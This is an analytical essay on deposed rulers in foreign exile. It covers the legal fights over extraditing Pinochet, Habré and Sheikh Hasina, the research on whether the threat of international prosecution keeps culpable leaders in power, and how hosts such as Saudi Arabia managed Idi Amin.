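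A host that hasn't joined the International Criminal Court can ignore its warrants without breaking any commitment it has made, unless the UN Security Council has ordered it to cooperate. Russia, Saudi Arabia and Equatorial Guinea are still bound by the Convention against Torture. But that convention relies on their own prosecutors, and none of the three has put a sheltered ruler on trial.

### Pinochet in London

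Augusto Pinochet of Chile travelled to London for medical treatment in 1998. On 16 October a Spanish court issued a warrant for him, and by the next day British police had arrested him in hospital. Spain wanted to try him for crimes committed mainly in Chile, mostly against people with no connection to Spain.

British judges disagreed about whether Pinochet, as a former head of state, could claim immunity. The High Court said on 28 October 1998 that he could. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided by three votes to two on 25 November that he could not. In January 1999 it set that decision aside because one of the majority, Lord Hoffmann, had not disclosed his links with Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case. Seven other judges reheard the appeal and ruled on 24 March, by six votes to one, that he had no immunity for torture, as *The Pinochet Case No. 3*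 (1999) records.

In the House of Lords' *Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis and Others, Ex Parte Pinochet* (1999), Lord Browne-Wilkinson explained that a head of state in office is immune from foreign courts for everything he does, but after leaving office keeps immunity only for his official acts. Pinochet's lawyers could therefore argue that torture by his security services was an official act, even if it was criminal. But the Convention against Torture defines torture as something done by officials or with their consent. If all those officials kept immunity for it, foreign courts could hardly ever try anyone under the convention. Lord Browne-Wilkinson concluded that states gave up immunity for torture by joining the convention, as Chile, Spain and Britain had all done by 8 December 1988.

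The vote makes Pinochet's defeat look much broader than it was. Extradition law usually requires double criminality, meaning that the act must be a crime in both countries. The judges held that the act must already have been a crime in Britain when he committed it. Torture abroad became a British crime only on 29 September 1988, about 17 months before he left power, and most of the 32 charges concerned the 1970s. The only torture charges left concerned one act in June 1989 and the last part of the alleged conspiracies. A charge of conspiring to murder people in Spain met the double criminality test, but most of the judges thought he was still immune from that charge because no treaty had removed his immunity.

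The immunity also belonged to Chile, not to Pinochet. Chile's elected government argued for it in London, although many of its members had opposed him. Immunity is least dependable when a ruler's successors want him punished, because they can waive it, as Chad did in 2002 for its deposed president, Hissène Habré.

A magistrate approved Pinochet's extradition in October 1999, but the final decision belonged to Jack Straw, the home secretary. In March 2000, after judges' rulings had allowed Britain to hold Pinochet for more than 16 months, Straw decided that he was too ill to stand trial and let him fly home. Pinochet died in Chile in 2006, facing several prosecutions there but never convicted.

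### Habré in Senegal

Unlike Pinochet, Habré was living under a host's protection. He had ruled Chad for eight years when rebels overthrew him on 1 December 1990, and Senegal granted him asylum. He lived undisturbed in Dakar until January 2000, when victims filed complaints against him there. A judge indicted him, but higher courts ruled in 2000 and 2001 that Senegal could not try him because it had never passed the law on torture committed abroad that the torture convention had required of it since 1987.

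Victims had also gone to court in Belgium, where some of them were citizens. In September 2005 a Belgian judge issued a warrant, and Belgium asked for Habré's extradition. A Dakar court replied that a former president kept his immunity, although Chad had already waived it and the House of Lords had rejected a similar claim. The next day Senegal's government referred the matter to the African Union, whose leaders told it in July 2006 to try Habré "on behalf of Africa". Senegal changed its criminal law in 2007 and its constitution in 2008, but then said it could not afford the trial.

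In 2010 the ECOWAS court ruled that trying Habré in the ordinary courts under the new laws would punish him retroactively, and that only a special international tribunal could try him. President Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal seemed to lose patience in July 2011 and announced that he would put Habré on a plane to Chad, where a court had sentenced him to death in absentia. He cancelled the flight after the UN's human rights chief warned that Habré could be tortured. Together these steps took more than a decade, and Senegal could defend almost every one of them in legal terms.

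Belgium had sued Senegal at the ICJ in 2009. On 20 July 2012, the court held that lack of money, the referral to the African Union and the ECOWAS ruling did not justify Senegal's delay in prosecuting Hissène Habré, and that a state could not rely on gaps in its own law. It found that Senegal should have opened an inquiry in 2000 at the latest, and ordered it to submit the case to its prosecutors "without further delay" if it did not extradite him.

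In August 2012, Senegal agreed with the African Union to create a special court in Dakar. Donors, including Chad, paid for it. Police arrested Habré in June 2013. On 30 May 2016, the court convicted him of crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture and sentenced him to life in prison. He died in 2021 while serving the sentence.

Senegal's change of president, as well as the ICJ judgment, may explain this result. Macky Sall had defeated Wade in March 2012, four months before the judgment, and Sall's government was already preparing to try Habré. The lawsuit had probably helped by making inaction embarrassing and by leading Senegal to promise in 2009 that it would not let Habré leave the country while the case was pending. Habré was still safe in Senegal for more than 22 years.

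### Hasina in India

Hasina fled to India on 5 August 2024. On 17 November 2025, Bangladesh's International Crimes Tribunal convicted her in absentia of crimes against humanity over her crackdown on the uprising, in which an estimated 1,400 or more protesters died. The judges sentenced her to imprisonment until death for inciting and ordering the killings. Huda explains that they also sentenced her to death under a separate charge, which concerned her order to use drones, helicopters and lethal weapons and the killing of 12 protesters at two places.

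Hasina had set up the same tribunal to try people accused of collaborating with Pakistan in the 1971 war of independence, and it sentenced several of her opponents to death. Some of the accused found asylum in Britain and elsewhere in Europe because Western courts would not send people back to such trials. Hasina can now raise the objections her opponents once raised against her.

Bangladesh formally asked India to extradite Sheikh Hasina on 21 November 2025, according to *How Would the Extradition of Sheikh Hasina from India to Bangladesh Work?* The request relies on the *Treaty between the Republic of India and People's Republic of Bangladesh* (2013), which Hasina's own government signed. The treaty obliges each country to surrender people whom the other has charged or convicted, with several exceptions.

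| Treaty article | What India could argue | How well it fits Hasina |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The offence was political | Badly, because the article excludes murder, culpable homicide and incitement to murder |
| 7 | Indian courts can try her instead | Possible on paper, but India would have to submit the case to its prosecutors and reconsider the request if they declined |
| 8 | The accusation was not "in good faith in the interests of justice" | Best, because India itself decides whether she has shown this |

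India can find support for the argument about good faith. The state chose Hasina's lawyer, and Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch called the trial unfair, as DW reports. The tribunal announced the proceedings in Bangladeshi newspapers even though it knew she was in New Delhi, according to Foysal. Opinio Juris' *Accountability as Instrument* (2026) adds that the judges admitted recordings of intercepted conversations without asking the prosecution to show that they were intercepted legally. But these are mostly complaints about the trial, while Article 8 concerns the accusation. Prosecutors can accuse someone in good faith even if her trial is then unfair. Huda, who criticises both the tribunal and the sentence, thinks there is overwhelming evidence of Hasina's involvement.

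The treaty has no clause on the death penalty or on trials in absentia. India could hardly object to either in principle, because its own law allows both and, as Foysal notes, it has extradited people who faced capital charges. India has not joined the Refugee Convention or ratified the Convention against Torture, but it has joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The covenant forbids executions after an unfair trial, which is probably India's best argument for refusal outside the treaty.

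Foysal thinks the lack of a retrial is the most serious defect. Bangladeshi law gives a person convicted by the tribunal thirty days to appeal, with no special provision for someone convicted in absentia. In November 2026 the law minister, Md Asaduzzaman, said that the Supreme Court could not extend the deadline. The treaty requires a country requesting a convicted person to state that she can no longer challenge the verdict. A more final conviction therefore makes it easier for Bangladesh to complete its paperwork, but also easier for India to call the process unfair.

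India has neither granted nor refused Bangladesh's request to extradite Sheikh Hasina. Its foreign ministry said in November 2025 that the request was under examination in "ongoing judicial and internal legal processes" (Lowy Institute). It gave much the same answer in July 2026 (The Daily Star, *Hasina's extradition*, 2026) and again on 25 November (IANS, *Sheikh Hasina's voluntary return to Bangladesh separate from extradition request*, 2026). The treaty sets no deadline for a decision, so India can keep examining the request indefinitely. Bangladesh also can't easily take India to the ICJ, as Belgium did with Senegal, because India does not accept the court's general jurisdiction over disputes with other Commonwealth countries.

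BBC Bangla reported in November 2026 that India wanted Hasina to have a new trial and a chance to appeal before it would surrender her. A Bangladeshi minister denied that the two countries had discussed such conditions, according to *'No such talks': Bangladesh denies India set conditions for Sheikh Hasina's extradition* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

Hasina has said she will return to Bangladesh voluntarily on 16 December, the anniversary of the country's victory in 1971. India treats her plan as separate from the extradition request, according to The Star's *India says Hasina's plan to return to Bangladesh separate from extradition request* (2026). Bangladesh's government refuses to give her a travel document and insists that India extradite her, as IANS's *Bangladesh rules out ex-PM Hasina's return through travel document* (2026) reported on 2 December. One minister said she could return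 only in handcuffs or under strict surveillance.

A government might refuse entry to a woman it wants to imprison because it could easily lose control of a public homecoming on a national holiday, whereas her formal surrender by India would show that India accepted the verdict. A voluntary return would suit India much better, since India would no longer have to choose between a former ally and her successors.

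### How much the law decides

Past use of the treaty suggests that India's reasons are mainly political. In November 2015, when Hasina was in power, Bangladesh handed over Anup Chetia, a separatist leader whom India had wanted for years. The same week, India returned Nur Hossain, whom Bangladesh accused of seven murders and later sentenced to death. The treaty and the death penalty were already in force, but India was dealing with a friendly government that had something to offer. The Lowy Institute expected India to use a treaty exception because it did not want to surrender a close ally. A host that wants to give up its guest can usually find a legal way to do so, as Togo did with Paul-Henri Damiba, the deposed ruler of Burkina Faso.

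Law has more influence when people outside the host's government can start a case. A Spanish judge started one against Pinochet, who was visiting Britain without a promise of shelter, and Habré's victims started cases in two countries. Year after year, they made it harder for Senegal to protect him, which gave a new president good reason to stop. Victims have far less chance of doing the same in Russia or Saudi Arabia.

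A host may also lose its legal reason for refusing if the requesting state removes the objection. Foysal suggests that Bangladesh could formally promise Hasina a retrial, and Huda recommends a trial with international help and no death penalty. If Bangladesh offered both, India would lose its most respectable arguments. It could still keep her, but would have to find another reason or admit it was protecting a friend. Russia could likewise no longer cite Assad's death sentence if Syria withdrew it.

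## Whether the threat of trial keeps rulers in power

Krcmaric (2020) argues in *The Justice Dilemma* that since the late 1990s a ruler's safety abroad has depended on what he did in office. A ruler who presided over mass atrocities now has to fear that his host will hand him to a foreign or international court, so he has more reason to stay and fight. One who was merely corrupt or unpopular can still retire abroad, as Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso did in 2014. The threat of trial may therefore prolong some wars, but it may also prevent some atrocities, because a ruler who foresees it has a reason not to order them.

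Courts threaten a ruler much more after he leaves office than before. In office he has an army to protect him. Omar al-Bashir governed Sudan for ten years after the ICC first issued a warrant for him. Once a ruler is abroad, his pursuers only have to persuade the host. Krcmaric (2014) argues in *The Price of Justice*, an early draft of this research, that a fallen ruler is worth so little to most hosts that even slight pressure can be enough. Western governments can't easily reassure a ruler by promising to leave him alone, because they could change their minds once he had given up his army, and courts they don't control could pursue him anyway.

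### Gaddafi in 2011

Muammar Gaddafi of Libya is the usual example of a ruler who stayed because of the threat of trial. Protests against him in February 2011 soon became a civil war. The UN Security Council referred Libya to the ICC on 26 February, and the court issued a warrant for him on 27 June. According to Krcmaric, several states offered him sanctuary. In *Before you go Supporting Exile for Gaddafi, Beware of What You Assume* (Justice in Conflict, June 2011), Mark Kersten noted that even governments that had supported the referral were looking for a country that might take him. Uganda, a member of the court, said he would be welcome. Gaddafi stayed, lost Tripoli in August and died on 20 October, after rebels captured him outside Sirte.

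Gaddafi had good reason to distrust the offers of asylum. Uganda would have been legally required to arrest him under the International Criminal Court's warrant. Countries outside the court had no such duty, because the Security Council only urged them to cooperate, but he could not know which of them would resist Western pressure to hand him over for the rest of his life. Krcmaric contrasts him with Ben Ali, who had left Tunisia weeks earlier without using overwhelming force and so presumably expected little pressure to send him to an international court.

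However, Gaddafi said on television on 22 February, four days before the referral, that he would die in Libya as a martyr, which makes the court look less decisive. He may have said this to steady his supporters, and he may already have feared a trial. But he had ruled for 41 years, his sons commanded troops and he still held the capital. A ruler in that position might well have fought on even in 1975, before the court existed.

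### The evidence on exile, war and mass killing

To find out whether rulers in general had changed their behaviour, Krcmaric compared leaders before and after 1998. The 2014 draft, which gives the most detail on the method, extends the Archigos data to 2010 and has one observation per leader per year from 1960, 7,481 in all. A leader becomes culpable in the year when state agents begin a campaign that deliberately kills at least 1,000 noncombatants from a particular group, and remains culpable until he leaves office. Ahmed Sékou Touré of Guinea, whose government carried out mass killings from 1960 to 1980, counts as culpable until his rule ended in 1984. The comparison accounts for the intensity of any civil war, attempts to overthrow the leader, his alignment with the West and whether the country was a democracy.

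The dividing year is 1998 because states adopted the treaty that created the ICC in July and British police arrested Pinochet in October. The draft relied on the arrest alone, on the grounds that the treaty could hardly explain a change in rulers' expectations when the court had no police and no jurisdiction over crimes committed before 2002. The published work treats both events as the turning point.

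The 2018 article reports the result on exile, and Krcmaric's book adds those on civil wars and mass killing.

| Outcome | Before 1998 | Since 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Going into exile | Culpable and other leaders went at almost the same rate | Culpable leaders were about six times less likely to go |
| Length of civil wars | Unrelated to the leader's culpability | A war was half as likely to end if the leader was culpable |
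| Starting a mass killing | The basis for comparison | Leaders were over six times less likely to start one |

The result on exile is the best supported. In the draft, leaders without mass killings behind them who faced some unrest went into exile about as often after 1998 as before, so any rival explanation has to account for why only the mass killers stopped going. Krcmaric also found no gap between culpable and other leaders from 1989 to 1997. This counts against the most obvious rival explanation, that the end of the Cold War cost many brutal rulers a superpower patron that might have taken them in. When he tested for the sharpest change in culpable leaders' rate of exile without specifying a date in advance, he found it in 1997, the last year before the supposed break.

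The size of the effect is much less certain, because few leaders go into exile in any period. The 95 percent range around the draft's estimate runs from culpable leaders having odds of exile about a third lower than other leaders' to having odds less than one-fortieth of theirs. This wide range suggests that only one or two culpable leaders in the sample went into exile after 1998. If so, one more exile would have cut a sixfold gap to three- or fourfold. With so few cases, the check on 1989 to 1997 could also easily have missed a moderate gap.

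The result on civil wars is weaker still. The draft compares 268 conflicts between a government and a rebel group that began before 1998 with 94 that began later. Even in the earlier period, a conflict was about a fifth less likely to end at any given time if the leader was culpable, though that could have been chance. In the later period, it was about half as likely to end. A change this large between the periods would appear almost one time in five even if nothing had changed.

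The figure for mass killing comes from comparing leaders since 1998 with earlier leaders. Every ruler faced the new courts at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and anything else that made mass killing rarer would produce the same result. Superpowers, for example, stopped arming the two sides in many civil wars. The estimate has also changed. Krcmaric's dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), reported an approximately fivefold decline.

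The case for the courts depends heavily on deterrence. Suppose fear of trial reduced the number of mass killings to a sixth of its earlier level, while the wars of the remaining culpable leaders lasted twice as long. The total time spent in such wars would still fall by about two thirds. But if the decline in mass killings had other causes, the courts' only effect would be to prolong wars.

Deterrence also makes the result on exile harder to interpret. If fear of trial restrains rulers who want to keep exile as an option, those who still commit mass killings will mostly be people who never meant to leave. They would seldom go into exile even if they could trust every host to protect them. Krcmaric tested for this selection effect and found no sign of it, but with so few exiles the test could easily have missed it.

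The threshold of 1,000 deaths also creates problems. Yahya Jammeh's government killed about 250 people, so he would count as a leader who had not committed atrocities, although Gambia wants to try him. Laurent Gbagbo of Ivory Coast, who refused exile after losing an election in 2010, is one of Krcmaric's main examples of a culpable leader who clung to power. ICC judges acquitted him in 2019, after he had spent more than seven years in detention. He is still a reasonable example of a leader with cause to fear trial, but the label "culpable" in these data reflects a researcher's judgement rather than a court's.

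### Exits since 2010

Kersten mentioned in 2011 that some studies had found exile and amnesty deals to be as common as during the Cold War. That is consistent with Krcmaric's results if most of the deals went to rulers who had not committed mass killings. Bashar al-Assad and Sheikh Hasina, who both fled in 2024, are harder to reconcile with those results. Assad was culpable by any definition, and Hasina may be too, since the UN's human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have been killed in the unrest around her fall. If only one or two culpable leaders went abroad between 1998 and 2010, two in a single year is a lot.

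Assad's long delay fits the theory better than his final departure. Krcmaric recounts that in December 2012, when rebels were pushing towards Damascus, Assad was reportedly "looking for a way out". He fought for twelve more years and left only when his army had collapsed. He then went to Russia, which has a Security Council veto, was already under heavy Western sanctions and had little more to lose by sheltering him. Hasina went to India, which Western governments want as a partner against China. Slight pressure would not move either host, so the draft's claim that hosts have little reason to keep a fallen ruler doesn't apply well to them.

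In other cases, the threat of trial may have kept rulers in power. Bashir stayed in Sudan until his generals overthrew and imprisoned him in April 2019. Nicolás Maduro reportedly made an end to the ICC's case one of his conditions for leaving Venezuela, though he also had American prosecutors to fear. Recent cases suggest that a culpable ruler can still go into exile if a powerful patron wants him, but that one without such a patron has far fewer places to go than Idi Amin had in 1979.

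### Gilligan's model of asylum and surrender

Even in theory, a court may not keep rulers in power. Gilligan (2006), in *Is Enforcement Necessary for Effectiveness?*, modelled a ruler who may commit atrocities and a foreign state that can offer him asylum. The foreign state wants him out of office and loses nothing by sheltering him. Without a court, it will offer asylum whenever that would persuade him to go. He can count on the offer, so his crimes do not make losing power any worse for him.

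A ruler can also surrender to the ICC, and might do so if its sentence would be milder than what his enemies at home would do to him. *The Effects and the Effectiveness of the International Criminal Court*, a thesis that examines Gilligan's model, finds it reasonable to assume that the sentence would be milder. The court cannot impose the death penalty, and its maximum sentence is 30 years in prison, or life for crimes of extreme gravity.

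The earlier scale illustrates the model. The ruler values power at 100, a safe retirement at 60 and punishment at home at 0. Assume the ruler values imprisonment in The Hague at 20.

| Ruler's chance of keeping power | Without the court | With the court |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Goes into exile | Surrenders |
| 20% to 60% | Goes into exile | Goes into exile |
| Above 60% | Stays | Stays |

In this example, keeping power is worth 100 to a ruler, a safe retirement 60, surrendering 20, and fighting and losing 0. For a ruler with a 10 percent chance of keeping power, fighting is worth 10. The foreign state knows he will surrender if it refuses him asylum, so it refuses. For a ruler with a 40 percent chance, fighting is worth 40, so the foreign state can remove him only by offering asylum. It does, and he accepts. Every ruler who would have left without the court still leaves, so no reign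 becomes longer. Some rulers who would otherwise have retired safely go to prison, and that risk should deter a few from committing massacres.

Krcmaric and Gilligan disagree mainly about whether a host faces consequences for sheltering a ruler. Krcmaric accepts that it might not if the court acted alone, but other governments can punish the host, and the ruler knows it. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that his host will eventually hand him to the court. Exile is then worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40, so a ruler whose chance of keeping power is between 40 and 60 percent fights on, though he would have left if he had fully trusted his host. The less rulers trust their hosts, the larger this group becomes.

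Events so far support Krcmaric on this point. Nigeria gave up Charles Taylor under American pressure, which could not have happened if sheltering him had no drawbacks for Nigeria. Krcmaric observed in 2014 that no head of state had ever voluntarily surrendered to an international tribunal. Gilligan's model implies that the most desperate rulers would do so, although they may overrate their chances until it is too late. Gbagbo and Gaddafi held out until their enemies captured them.

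The political scientist Charli Carpenter, in *Fuzzy Logic* (Duck of Minerva, 2008), questioned another of Gilligan's assumptions, that hosts offer asylum to get dictators out of power. She asked why hosts who cared so much about this would wait until a dictator was about to fall. She thought personal connections between heads of government explained many offers just as well. Saudi Arabia's treatment of Ben Ali supports her view, because he had already lost power when he landed there. A host acting on personal ties would also take in a ruler desperate enough to surrender to the court, which would then punish nobody.

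Gilligan also treats the ruler's chance of survival as fixed. According to the thesis, however, the ICC's involvement may make an opposition more cautious about using violence, because the court prosecutes rebels as well as governments. That could make the ruler safer in office and less willing to leave. The thesis also describes a model by Emily Ritter and Scott Wolford in which the court offers lenient terms before an arrest. In the model, some rulers who would otherwise have stayed at large surrender, but the prospect of leniency encourages more crimes.

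### Amnesties at home and rebel leaders abroad

A ruler can also step down under an amnesty and stay in his country, but the ICC may rule out that choice too. *Intermestic Dynamics of Power Transitions in Dictatorships* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017) describes a study by Monika Nalepa and Emilia Powell of when culpable dictators left office between 1998 and 2007. Nalepa and Powell treated the ICC as stronger where a country and its neighbours had joined it. Where the court was weak, the predicted chance that a dictator would leave rose from about 50 percent if the opposition had killed no civilians to over 90 percent if it had killed 12,623. The chance stayed close to zero where the court was strong, however many civilians the opposition had killed.

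They argue that an opposition with crimes of its own can make a more believable promise of amnesty, because if it breaks the promise, it risks being prosecuted along with the former ruler. A strong court removes this protection because it may prosecute both sides whatever they agree. The percentages look too high to describe dictators in general, and countries that join the court differ from those that don't in ways that could affect how their rulers leave. Still, the contrast is hard to reconcile with Gilligan's conclusion that the court does not prolong reigns.

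Kim examined rebel leaders' decisions from 1989 to 2017 and found that those implicated in serious abuses were more likely to go into exile as their home state became more exposed to international justice. Kim measured this exposure by the state's laws, the treaties it had joined and how far the ICC had intervened there, all of which make it harder for a government to promise a lasting amnesty. In April 2008, for example, the ICC made public a warrant for the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda. Laurent Nkunda, who led another armed group, then said he did not trust the government's promise of amnesty. The peace accord collapsed later that year, and in January 2009 Nkunda fled to Rwanda, his former backer, which detained him.

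Fear of the army explains this pattern less convincingly, because soldiers hunt rebel leaders whether or not they have committed atrocities, and a government that respects international law presumably kills fewer of its captives. Kim's results are not directly comparable with Krcmaric's, however, because Kim defines culpability far more broadly. A rebel leader counts as culpable if Amnesty International's annual reports documented any human rights violation by his group during his leadership. That definition covers 245 of the 434 leaders, but only 105 led groups that killed more than 50 civilians in a year.

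The threat of trial may therefore keep a sitting ruler at home but drive a rebel abroad. The ruler is safest at home while he holds office, so courts that can reach him abroad give him a reason to stay. The rebel is already in danger at home, where an amnesty was his best hope of safety. When the courts undermine that amnesty, he has to look for a host that is unlikely to prosecute him or give him up. A ruler whose army has collapsed is in much the same position as the rebel, which may be why Assad finally left.

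## What hosts demand of exiled rulers, and what exiles do from abroad

A ruler who arrives without an army has little left to bargain with, so the host sets the terms of his stay and can change them later. Hosts rarely publish these terms, so the evidence comes mostly from diplomats, journalists and the exiles' own behaviour. Typically, the ruler must keep quiet in public and stay out of politics, and the host provides a house, guards and sometimes an allowance.

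Saudi Arabia banned Ben Ali from political activity, according to Kubota and colleagues, and the soldiers guarding his palace could see who visited him. Bashar al-Assad also lives under guard, in Moscow.

Some hosts want exiled rulers to speak publicly. Russia put Viktor Yanukovych in front of the press within a week of his flight from Kyiv, and Equatorial Guinea lets Yahya Jammeh send recordings to his followers in Gambia. A host has most reason to silence an exile when it wants good relations with his successor or wants people to forget he is there.

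A host can punish a disobedient exile by stopping his allowance, cutting off his telephone or refusing to let him back in after a trip. Stopping the allowance works only if he has no other money. Expelling him is the harshest penalty short of handing him over, but it also ends the host's control over him. Idi Amin's exile shows how one host dealt with a guest who repeatedly tested the rules.

### Idi Amin in Saudi Arabia

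Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971, and estimates of the number killed under his rule run to 300,000. Tanzanian troops and Ugandan rebels drove him out in April 1979. *Idi Amin waits in the wings for his people's call* (Sengupta, 1997) reports that the Libyans flew him to safety with two wives and a dozen children. Libya had been his ally, but Muammar Gaddafi expelled him after eight months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989).

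Amin then went to Saudi Arabia, stopping first in Iraq according to CBS News. Dawn's AFP obituary, *Idi Amin led quiet life in S. Arabia*, dates his arrival to the mid-1980s, several years too late. In May 1980, The Press' *'Amin in Jeddah'* relayed a Newsweek report that foreign diplomats had seen him in Jeddah. He was living in a hotel with an entourage that included 19 children, and may have taken over a whole floor.

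The usual explanation for his welcome is religion. RFE/RL writes that the Saudi government offered him sanctuary as a Muslim. In 1999 a Saudi diplomat cited Bedouin hospitality as the reason for not giving him up, according to Human Rights Watch (2003). Neither reason explains much about why the kingdom wanted a guest whom another Muslim government had just dropped.

The fullest account of Idi Amin's terms of exile is a January 1989 news report reproduced in The Uganda Today's *Saudi Arabia block Idi Amin’s return*. The Saudis gave him a villa in Jeddah, a monthly allowance, two cars and a telephone, on the understanding that he would avoid the press and give up politics. An October 1998 Associated Press story, reproduced in Uganda Mission's *Idi Amin File 1*, adds drivers, cooks and maids, and says the Saudis demanded that he stay silent and out of politics in return.

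Idi Amin's villa and allowance in Saudi Arabia are well established. Reports from 1989 to 2003 agree on both, and Jeddah residents could tell AFP which district he lived in. Nobody reported the size of the allowance. The ban on politics is mentioned just as often, but it is less clear where that claim came from. The 1989 report relied on anonymous Arab diplomats, and the Associated Press noted that the Saudis would not talk about Amin. Later articles may have repeated earlier ones.

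There is less reason to think he was confined. The Associated Press reported that he took evening walks along the coast and attended Friday prayers at a nearby mosque. The Mail & Guardian reported that locals saw him in shopping malls, where he told a reporter he was happier than he had been as president.

If the ban was already in force in 1985, the Saudis did not enforce it strictly. When Ugandan officers overthrew President Milton Obote that July, Amin gave two telephone interviews from Jeddah the same day. The Los Angeles Times' *‘I Am Very Powerful,’ Ex-Dictator Tells Military Mutineers* reports that he offered to support the new leaders if they took his advice and let exiles return, and threatened to topple them if they refused. He claimed the plotters had briefed him the day before and he was in close contact with followers who wanted to make him president again. In another interview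 that October, he said he hoped to go back, according to Learning on Screen's *Idi Amin on his exile in Saudi Arabia* (1985).

The Saudis may have complained to him in private, and they may have imposed or tightened the ban because of these interviews. In either case, he kept his home in Jeddah.

### The trip to Zaire

In January 1989 Amin slipped out of Saudi Arabia with one of his sons and flew to Kinshasa, Zaire, by way of Nigeria and Congo. He carried a false Zairian passport in another name and stuck to that identity when the police questioned him, but hotel employees had recognised him, according to Deseret News' *Zairians arrest, issue deport orders for Idi Amin*. The Los Angeles Times dates his appearance in Zaire to 3 January, while The Uganda Today dates it to 10 January. The later date fits better with his return to Jeddah around the beginning of February after three weeks away.

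Amin came from north-western Uganda, near the country's 350-mile border with Zaire. TIME could not establish whether he was visiting Zaire or trying to reach home. An Arab ambassador in Riyadh attributed the trip to his "nagging desire to recapture power". People close to Amin said he had expected the Saudis to use their influence to reinstate him, which suggests that he had badly misunderstood what his hosts wanted.

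Uganda demanded Amin's extradition. Zaire instead sent him to Senegal to catch a flight to Riyadh, but Saudi officials stopped him from boarding, and Senegal sent him back to Kinshasa. His wife and 22 of his children were still in Jeddah. The ambassador said that he had stretched Saudi hospitality to its limits and would not be allowed back.

The ambassador was wrong, and the Saudis readmitted Amin within a few weeks. They made no public comment while he was stranded, so we can only guess at their reasons. Keeping him out carried little risk for them as long as another country was willing to hold him. But Zaire and Senegal had each tried to send him elsewhere, and if the Saudis had kept refusing him, he might have ended up on trial in Uganda or free near its border. A trial would have embarrassed the Saudi government, which had sheltered him for nine years. Amin may also have made promises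 about his future conduct, though no report mentions any.

Amin caused less trouble afterwards. When the Ugandan press reported in 1995 that he was backing the West Nile Bank Front, a rebel group in the north-west led by one of his former ministers, he denied it and said he had no interest in returning. *Amin Stays Put In Jeddaha* (Onapito-Ekomoloit, 1995) quotes him as saying, "I'm not badly off at all". He gave that interview to a Ugandan state newspaper and another in 1999, so the Saudis cannot by then have been applying their demand for silence to every conversation with a journalist. He could talk about his accordion, fishing in the Red Sea and the green bananas flown in for him from Uganda.

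Money probably helped keep Amin quiet. Sengupta reported that most of the funds Amin had allegedly stolen were gone by 1997, which left him dependent on the Saudi allowance. Amin denied taking any state money. Exile seems to have changed his behaviour more than his ambitions, since Sengupta also found him convinced that Ugandans still loved him and would call him back.

No court ever tried Amin. He entered the King Faisal Specialist Hospital in Jeddah on 18 July 2003 and died there on 16 August, according to CBS News' *Idi Amin*.

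### How much trouble exiles cause

Of the 91 exiled leaders whom Kubota and colleagues traced, almost half influenced politics at home from abroad, and a quarter remained heads of their parties. The researchers counted influence only if supporters or the new government reacted substantially, for example if the exile negotiated with the government, intervened in an election or ordered followers to attempt a coup. Criticism in the media that nobody acted on did not count. François Bozizé of the Central African Republic, whom rebels overthrew in 2013, qualified because he set up a political organisation in Benin, worked with regional leaders at home and pressed the government to let him return.

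Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch found in *I'll Be Back?* that exiled rulers destabilise their home countries. They based this on two comparisons. The first used their own dataset, Leaders in Exile, and linked exiled leaders to instability across countries.

That comparison alone can't show that the exiles caused it. Rulers flee from coups, uprisings and civil wars, and a country that has just had one of these is more likely to have another, even if the old ruler stays out of politics. After a coup, for example, the army knows that it can remove a president.

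Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch therefore also compared leaders who escaped into exile with leaders whom their opponents killed. Both groups usually lose power violently, so their countries should be about equally unstable at the outset. The main difference is that an exiled ruler is alive to raise money, give orders and serve as a figurehead. Exile was linked to instability in this comparison too, which makes it much harder to attribute the whole result to existing instability.

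Some doubt remains because rulers do not escape at random. A ruler who reaches an airport often has loyal troops holding the road, and those troops could rebel later with or without him. Successors who kill a ruler may also be better organised or more willing to crush his followers. Both would make exile look more destabilising than it is. But killing a ruler can provoke revenge, which would hide part of the harm that exiles do.

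The finding is also easy to misuse as an argument against exit deals, because almost any living ruler will look worse than a dead one, who can't plot. Mediators usually have to choose between exile and a ruler who stays to fight, and continued fighting may do far more damage than plotting from abroad.

DeSisto and Nugent's study of revolutions, which they describe in Good Authority, found that 31 percent of revolutionary episodes between 1900 and 2014 involved at least one challenger who had been in exile. These episodes were longer and deadlier than the others, and the difference was larger when exiles led the movement directly or won support from foreign governments. Most of the exiles in the study were opposition figures like Lenin and Castro, not former rulers, who may have more money and more enemies. But a former ruler needs the same foreign support, and his host is the obvious government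 to ask. A host that wants its guests to fight can equip them and give them a base, as Libya did for Chadian rebels.

### Which rulers return to politics

The figures in Hidaka and colleagues' 2022 draft do not fully support their conclusion that most exiled leaders eventually resume power. Of the 91 exiles, 53 returned, and 58 percent of those who returned (about 31, or roughly a third of all exiles) held public office again. They report that an "additional" 19 percent of those who returned became head of state again, but it is unclear whether the 58 percent already includes them. Even if it doesn't, only about 41 of the 91 regained any office.

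*Returning home to politics* (2026), which the International Political Science Review published online in April, examines the conditions under which exiled leaders can re-enter politics. The 2022 draft offers limited evidence on how they get home. Governments at home had prosecuted about a third of the exiles and pardoned 18 percent. Most of those who returned did so with permission, so a ruler's chances of returning depend heavily on who governs after him. João Bernardo Vieira of Guinea-Bissau fled to Portugal in 1999 after losing a civil war. In 2005 he received an amnesty, went home and won the presidential election. Soldiers killed him four years later.

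Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti went home without any such arrangement. Krcmaric counts his retirement in France as a "golden parachute", but much of his fortune was gone by the time he flew back to Port-au-Prince on 16 January 2011. He said he had come to help Haiti recover from the previous year's earthquake. Many Haitians suspected that he wanted to obtain about $6 million frozen in Swiss accounts before a new Swiss law made the money easier to confiscate.

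Two days after Duvalier landed in Haiti, police took him to court, and prosecutors opened a corruption case. A judge ruled in 2012 that it was too late to try him for killings and torture. An appeals court reversed that ruling in February 2014, but Duvalier died that October, still awaiting trial. He never regained office, but he spent much of his time free and ate in expensive restaurants. France had apparently not pressed him to leave and had done little to keep him there, and Haiti's courts were unprepared for the case that followed his return.

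### What the successor gains from a controlled guest

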